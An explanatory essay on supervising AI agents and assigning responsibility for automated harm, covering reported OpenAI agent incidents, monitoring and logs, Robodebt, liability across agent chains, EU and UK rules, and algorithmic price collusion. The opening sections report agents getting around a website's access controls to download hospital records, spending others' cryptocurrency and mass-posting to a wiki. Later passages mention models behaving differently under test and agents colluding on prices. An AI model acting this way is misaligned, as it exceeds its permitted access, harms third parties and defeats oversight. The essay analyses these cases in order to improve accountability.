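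In a more serious related case in June, an OpenAI model tried to get hospital data from a government website that the company hasn't named. When the site denied it access, the model got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning, but it carried on. The automated grader marked some of the model's responses as correct and others as incorrect. Forlini counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's list by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The company discovered or disclosed most of them only months later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that it had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents (The Irish Times, *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites*, 2026).

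These incidents, which critics cite as proof that people can't keep up with agents, are better evidence that OpenAI wasn't looking hard enough. A monitor has plenty to notice when a model repeatedly generates questions about whether it is acting ethically. Görgen relays a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, employees warned that OpenAI wasn't adequately monitoring new models during tests. Managers reportedly told them that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report also shows that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

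OpenAI has since improved its grading and blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. In October the evaluator METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

It is too early to tell whether detection has become faster. OpenAI disclosed the grader's misbehaviour of October 6 within ten days, whereas a model's spending of someone else's cryptocurrency in June was not discovered until September. But a list made in mid-October can include only the early-October incidents that someone found quickly, not any that OpenAI will take months to find.

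### Judging agents by their results

Companies already supervise much human work by its results, and some apply the same approach to agents. Snyder, in *AI agents are here. Do we still need this many managers?*, expects every task done by AI to have a performance measure and a person who answers for it. The bank BNY combines this approach with continuous monitoring of its "digital employees", and its staff stay accountable for what the agents do (Fortune, 2026).

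Monitoring results, like checking at random, reveals common faults much sooner than rare ones. Suppose agents handle 10,000 refunds a day, and about 200 normally lead to complaints, with chance variation of roughly 14 in either direction. If a new fault spoils one refund in a hundred, about 100 more people complain, and the manager notices the same day without reading any logs. If the agents instead send ten customers' bank details to strangers, the ten extra complaints are too few to distinguish from normal variation.

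Good results can also hide bad conduct. Most of the activity in OpenAI's review came from routine research tasks, in which agents went to government websites because those sites are authoritative. A manager who saw only the answers would have been satisfied. Something similar may have happened when about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Mathematicians can check the solution, but Davenport notes that OpenAI couldn't rule out that the agents had benefited from the private data of a researcher who was close to solving it.

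Some errors are visible only in an agent's intermediate steps. An agent that alters a data file early in an analysis, for example, can still produce a plausible chart. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, list altered data, deleted files and misallocated resources among the ways agents fail in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026). They describe real-time monitoring, auditing afterwards, and steering, which means correcting an agent while it works. Steering requires someone who understands the task well enough to notice when the agent is going wrong, so it suits a scientist supervising two agents far better than a manager supervising a thousand.

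### Asymmetric understanding

Reviewers can read an agent's every step and still not understand why it acted. The economist Markus Brunnermeier calls this asymmetric understanding and contrasts it with asymmetric information. In a case of asymmetric information, the seller of a used car may know that the gearbox is failing when the buyer doesn't, but the buyer would understand if the seller told the truth. An AI agent might sell bonds because of a pattern for which people have no concept, so even a truthful agent couldn't explain the sale to them. Meanwhile, the agent can learn how people think and predict what they will do.

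Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that this makes misaligned aims undetectable, because nobody can check from outside whether an agent's aims match its owner's if its reasons can't be translated into human terms. Market prices would also carry less information, because people couldn't tell what had moved them. Central banks would be at a disadvantage against traders that read them better than they read the traders. He calls circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion" under these conditions. He wants simpler, blunter rules and markets split into segments so that a human fallback survives.

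It is unclear who would use a human fallback. One version might reserve part of government bond trading for people and simple programs, with separate dealers and records. It would have to operate every day, since traders who had not set a price for five years would be little use in a crisis. Splitting the market would leave fewer buyers and sellers in each part, so prices would usually be worse. Firms would also be tempted to use AI secretly in the reserved part or copy prices from the AI market, in which case prices in both would fall together.

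Brunnermeier presents this as preparation for an extreme scenario and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. He also accepts that explainability is a matter of degree. His argument is most convincing for programs that learn to trade purely by trial and error, because nothing in their training encourages them to use human concepts. Agents built on language models are different because those models were trained on human writing, and Baker and colleagues showed that the reasoning they write down is at least partly informative. Human traders are also often wrong about why they made a trade, but a bank can usually predict what they will do from long experience of people like them, whereas it has only a few years' experience of agents.

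### What logs can add

Defenders of agents reply that human supervision was never complete. No manager listens to every phone call, and auditors have always relied on samples. Dan Davies, who writes about finance, compares agents to macros in *a bad tool always blames the workman* (2026). Macros are recorded sequences of commands that office workers use to automate spreadsheets, and Davies writes that some people's have grown until they amount to company software sitting in a private folder. Bank supervisors have struggled with them for years. An agent that logs every step can be much easier to investigate than a clerk's memory or a forgotten macro.

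Records have already made agents' behaviour visible after the fact. In September researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Transluce likewise relied on public web archives. Investigators could rarely reconstruct 17,000 conversations between human conspirators.

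In both cases, though, the evidence came from other people's records rather than the company's. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs of the July incidents and complained in a follow-up letter that it hadn't released them (Casar (2026)). Senator Richard Blumenthal is troubled by reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing of the failures and that its newest model is "even less auditable" than earlier ones (Blumenthal (2026)). OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold the logs, which could contain private data or show others how to repeat an attack. But outsiders can't check a developer's account against logs that only the developer can read.

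Logs also help only if they record the right things. Engineers can store all of a model's inputs and outputs, but Brunnermeier points out that they often still can't use those records to explain a complex decision faithfully. That matters less when people only need to know what an agent did. If a log shows that an agent opened a wallet nobody gave it, they have enough evidence to stop the agent without knowing why it did so.

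A company could send a copy of its agents' logs to an outside archive as the agents write them, so that nobody could edit or withhold them later. The archive would hold a great deal of customers' data, and its staff would need AI monitors too, because 60,000 entries an hour is far more than they could read.

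## Who answers for a wrong automated decision

A log can show that an agent made a mistake, but someone still has to correct it. Australia failed badly at correcting the mistakes of a debt-collection scheme that used a simple formula rather than AI agents.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, reported on it in July 2023. Australia pays benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the scheme took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

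Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. The scheme spreads the 26,000 dollars on the tax office's record evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, or 1,000 dollars each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 (a simplified rule), the scheme calculates an overpayment of 450 dollars for each fortnight on benefits, or 5,850 in total. A 10% penalty brings the bill to 6,435 dollars, although the person owes nothing.

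Income averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about this in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking that officials "can't possibly have done that".

For years, officials had compared the same two sets of figures and treated a mismatch only as a reason to look into a case. Staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted the person, then the employer if necessary. From September 2016 the scheme sent 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the debt. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would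 reply online. In trials only about 40% had made contact, so the department could expect to bill most people by default.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to Beach (2026), the judge in the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. He also noted many documented deaths connected with the debts.

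### Five years of warnings

In 2014, government lawyers doubted that averaging was lawful. The proposal that went to the cabinet the next year didn't mention it. By January 2017, the press was reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts. The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme, but officials misled him about the legal advice, and he endorsed the calculations in his report.

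A tribunal ruled several times that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. It recalculated the debts in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised. The government stopped the practice in November 2019, after two recipients took it to the Federal Court.

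The Australian government then refunded or cancelled the debts, and in 2021 it settled the class action for a further 112 million dollars. Justice Murphy, who approved that settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission later uncovered new evidence, the claimants reopened the case, and in June 2026 the court approved another 475 million dollars. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), which works out at roughly 3,500 dollars each after the commission owed to the company that funded the case. People who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028 for their money (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*).

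Few individuals have answered for any of this. Australia's anti-corruption commission investigated six people and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and the other by misleading the ombudsman in 2017. It referred neither official to prosecutors, because some key admissions could not be used in court (NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*).

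### What the victims lacked

Robodebt's formula did what its designers intended, whereas the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, made by Fujitsu, was faulty. It showed money missing from branches when none was, and more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches were convicted of crimes such as theft. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. The accused could rarely produce any, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of the faults.

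More advanced technology would not have solved most of these problems. Many Robodebt recipients had no proper notice, because the letters went to old addresses or didn't warn them that confirming their yearly income would lead to averaging. They weren't given reasons for their debts, because the bills didn't show the calculation. They could appeal, but a successful appeal corrected only one debt, and the formula stayed in use. No named official was clearly responsible for stopping the scheme when rulings went against it. One department ran the scheme, and another, which was responsible for the law behind it, took little interest in the rulings until 2018.

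IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission as calling the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. It was a key factor in the scale of the harm, but a manual version in 2015 also used the tax office's figures to bill people who didn't reply. Putting officials back into the process would have produced fewer false debts, but those debts would still have been unlawful.

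### A wrong booking in a chain of five companies

With AI agents, a mistake can pass through several companies before it reaches the person it harms. Suppose a traveller asks a travel company's agent for a room from "03/04 to 05/04", meaning two nights in April, at 142 euros a night. The travel company rents the agent from a provider, which built it on a developer's model. The agent passes the dates to another firm's subagent, which reads them the American way, as March 4 to May 4. The subagent books 61 nights at a non-refundable rate and pays 8,662 euros instead of 284.

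| Company | What it could have done | What records it probably holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to ask about ambiguous dates | The model's inputs and outputs, for a limited time |
| Agent provider | Make the agent write months as words | The request and the message to the subagent |
| Travel company | Require approval above 1,000 euros | The customer's contract and the payment |
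| Subagent's operator | Confirm the dates before paying | The message it received and the booking it made |
| Hotel | Query a 61-night stay | The booking and the money |

Any of the five could have prevented the mistake, but none can see all of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is typical. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. Customers know the task but often not the weaknesses, and commercial secrecy keeps each side from learning what the other knows.

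The traveller's best claim is against the travel company, because that is the company they have a contract with. Companies usually can't avoid liability by blaming their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a fare, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The travel company can then try to recover the money from the AI agent's provider, but software contracts often cap what the provider owes. If the cap is a year's fees and the fee is 100 euros a month, the travel company can recover at most 1,200 of the 8,378 euros lost.

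A direct claim against the developer would probably fail. New EU rules on defective products cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They compensate people for injury and for damage to property or data, but not for financial loss alone.

Whether the hotel can keep the payment depends on what it should have noticed. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law, which countries may adopt. It holds the user of an automated system to the system's transactions unless the other side knew or should have known that the system was acting in an unintended way. A hotel might reasonably assume that a 61-night booking was for a long work assignment. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a clearer case, in which an agent running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices gave away a PlayStation 5. The recipient could hardly have thought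 that the machine's owner wanted that.

If the traveller had used a personal agent instead, there would be no travel company to claim from. The booking would probably bind the traveller, who would have to rely on consumer law and the agent provider's terms. Banks in the EU must refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, but the traveller did authorise the agent to pay. It isn't clear whether that authorisation covers a payment thirty times too large.

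Reed and colleagues also worry that the law usually makes people liable for an agent or machine only if they could have foreseen the risk and failed to guard against it. If nobody could have foreseen what an AI agent would do, perhaps nobody is liable. That seems too pessimistic for an error like this one. A travel company can't predict which booking will go wrong, but it can predict that some will. The researchers would keep the firm that uses the agent primarily responsible, and extend regulation to developers and intermediaries according to what each knew and controlled. (Microsoft funded the work, though the proposal would put more duties on companies like Microsoft.)

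### Tracing the mistake and paying for it

Tang and Saadé want investigators to be able to trace which agent acted, what it did and what authority it had at each step. In the hotel case, each message would carry an identifier for the agent, the name of a responsible company and the limits of the agent's permission. Investigators could then see from both sides' logs that one agent sent "03/04 to 05/04" and the other sent the hotel "March 4 to May 4".

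An identifier tied only to an agent's software is easy to shed. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that a developer can copy an agent, or change it by 1%, at almost no cost and release it under a new name. The identifier should therefore lead to a company within a court's jurisdiction, much as a number plate leads to the car's keeper. Criminals will still use false identifiers. The traveller also needs a right to see the logs, since five companies may each call theirs confidential.

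A public register would show which automated systems an organisation uses. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language, release the rules for independent experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also wanted a body with the power to audit such systems. Releasing the rules would have worked well against Robodebt, because anyone who saw the rule could have found the error with simple arithmetic. It would work less well for an agent, because nobody has written down its behaviour as a rule.

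Liability rules can give companies a reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose this kind of error happens once in 10,000 bookings and costs 8,000 euros on average, or 80 cents a booking. Suppose also that confirming the dates costs 5 cents a booking. If contracts cap what the subagent's operator owes at 100 euros per error, errors cost the operator only 1 cent a booking, so it saves money by not checking. If the operator owes the full amount, checking is well worth the cost.

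But first the traveller has to prove whose fault it was. The law could let the traveller claim full compensation from any company in the chain and leave the companies to divide the cost. That would help the traveller a great deal, although the richest company would often pay for a poorer one's carelessness. In 2025, however, the European Commission withdrew a proposed law that would have made fault by AI companies easier to prove.

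Compulsory insurance would protect the traveller if the responsible company went bankrupt. Insurance works best when claims are unrelated. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of a claim for 100,000 euros. If the claims are independent, the insurer will almost always pay between 7 and 13 million euros a year. If all the firms use the same model and one fault hits them together once a century, the average is still 10 million a year, but the insurer needs a billion euros in the year of the fault. Insurers may well refuse to cover such a fault, although that is when people would need the insurance most.

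### Winning an appeal and changing the system

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) judges accountability by whether an independent body can find out what happened, make those responsible justify it, and impose consequences, and by whether the people affected can challenge a decision and have it overturned. COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use in sentencing to estimate the risk that an offender will commit another crime, does poorly because its owner treats the method as a trade secret. Disclosure would solve much of that problem because the method is ordinary statistics, but it would help less with a language model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

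The Robodebt tribunal could examine a case and cancel a debt, but it couldn't make the department stop averaging. A right to contest would be far stronger if repeated defeats had an automatic effect. After ten rulings against the same method, for instance, a department could be required to appeal or suspend it within 30 days. The royal commission recommended the milder steps of publishing important rulings and bringing them to the attention of senior officials. The person who hears an appeal must also have the time and skill to disagree with the automated decision, which reviewers often lack.

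### The EU's delayed duties and Britain's named managers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 would give people much of what Robodebt's victims lacked, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. People can also ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, the EU has since delayed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025.

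Neither Robodebt nor the hotel booking would clearly fall under the high-risk rules. Reclaiming benefits is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and a fixed formula written by officials, like Robodebt's, probably doesn't qualify. A booking agent does qualify as AI, but booking hotels isn't on the list. EU data-protection law fills part of the gap by restricting fully automated decisions with serious effects, however simple the software. Where it allows such decisions, it usually gives people the right to have a person review them.

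Six months is also a short time to keep logs. Robodebt pursued people over income from up to five years earlier, and by then an agent's records might be as hard to find as the payslips were. Gardhouse and colleagues object more broadly that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. The provider might have assessed the travel company's agent before the faulty subagent existed.

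Britain has no comparable AI law and relies mostly on existing regulators. In finance, though, it already has something close to the named person whom Robodebt lacked. Banks and other financial firms must make a senior manager responsible for each main part of the business, and regulators can fine that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent a breach. This rule applies whether the firm uses a spreadsheet or an agent, and it applies now rather than from 2027. But it covers only finance, and nobody has settled what reasonable steps are for an agent that chooses its own methods. A review for the Financial Conduct Authority, quoted by Reed and colleagues, accepts that there may be AI decisions for which the regulator can't hold anyone responsible.

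### Harm that no single agent caused

All these remedies assume that some agent or company made a mistake. In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli asks what happens when none did. Baronchelli's test is whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach someone with the authority to put it right. The argument borrows from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that a person who authorises a representative is the author of what the representative agrees to. Each bargain an agent makes therefore has an author, but the going price that emerges from thousands of bargains has none.

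In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, whom Baronchelli cites, simple pricing algorithms learned, without communicating, to charge more than competition would allow. Other researchers found the same in simulations with language models, and harmless-looking changes to the models' instructions affected how far prices rose.

Suppose 200 landlords in a city each let an agent set their rents. The agents learn that whenever one cuts its rent the others follow, so they stop cutting. A flat that would cost 1,000 euros a month under competition now costs 1,080, which is 960 euros more a year for the tenant. Identifiers and logs would show which agent set the rent and that it did what its landlord asked. The tenant can demand reasons, and the landlord can truthfully answer that this is the market rate. Competition law forbids firms to agree on prices, but it generally lets them watch and respond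 to one another's prices. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a rent-setting software company to which many landlords had given private data. If the agents learned separately from public listings, there would be no such company to sue.

The tenant may not know about the loss. Baronchelli describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents traded goods for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for 38 dollars with a weaker model as the agent and 65 dollars with a stronger one. Yet people with the weaker agent rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did, so someone has to look for such harm without waiting for complaints. Idowu and colleagues describe software that already checks public contract bids for signs of a cartel, and similar checks could compare agents' prices. They also cite a simulation in which penalising algorithms for charging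 above the market average nearly eliminated collusion. A real regulator would have to avoid punishing firms that charge more because they offer something better.

Britain comes closest to passing Baronchelli's test. Its Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes without proving that any firm broke the law, and approved consumer groups can file a "super-complaint" that the authority must answer within 90 days. A tenants' case could therefore reach a body with the power to order changes. But the investigation might take two years, and it could change how agents set future rents without refunding what tenants had already paid. Baronchelli also expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents strictly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. If the landlords' agents ran on several platforms in different countries, the British authority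 could impose rules for renting in Britain but would struggle to get the records needed to check that the agents obeyed them.
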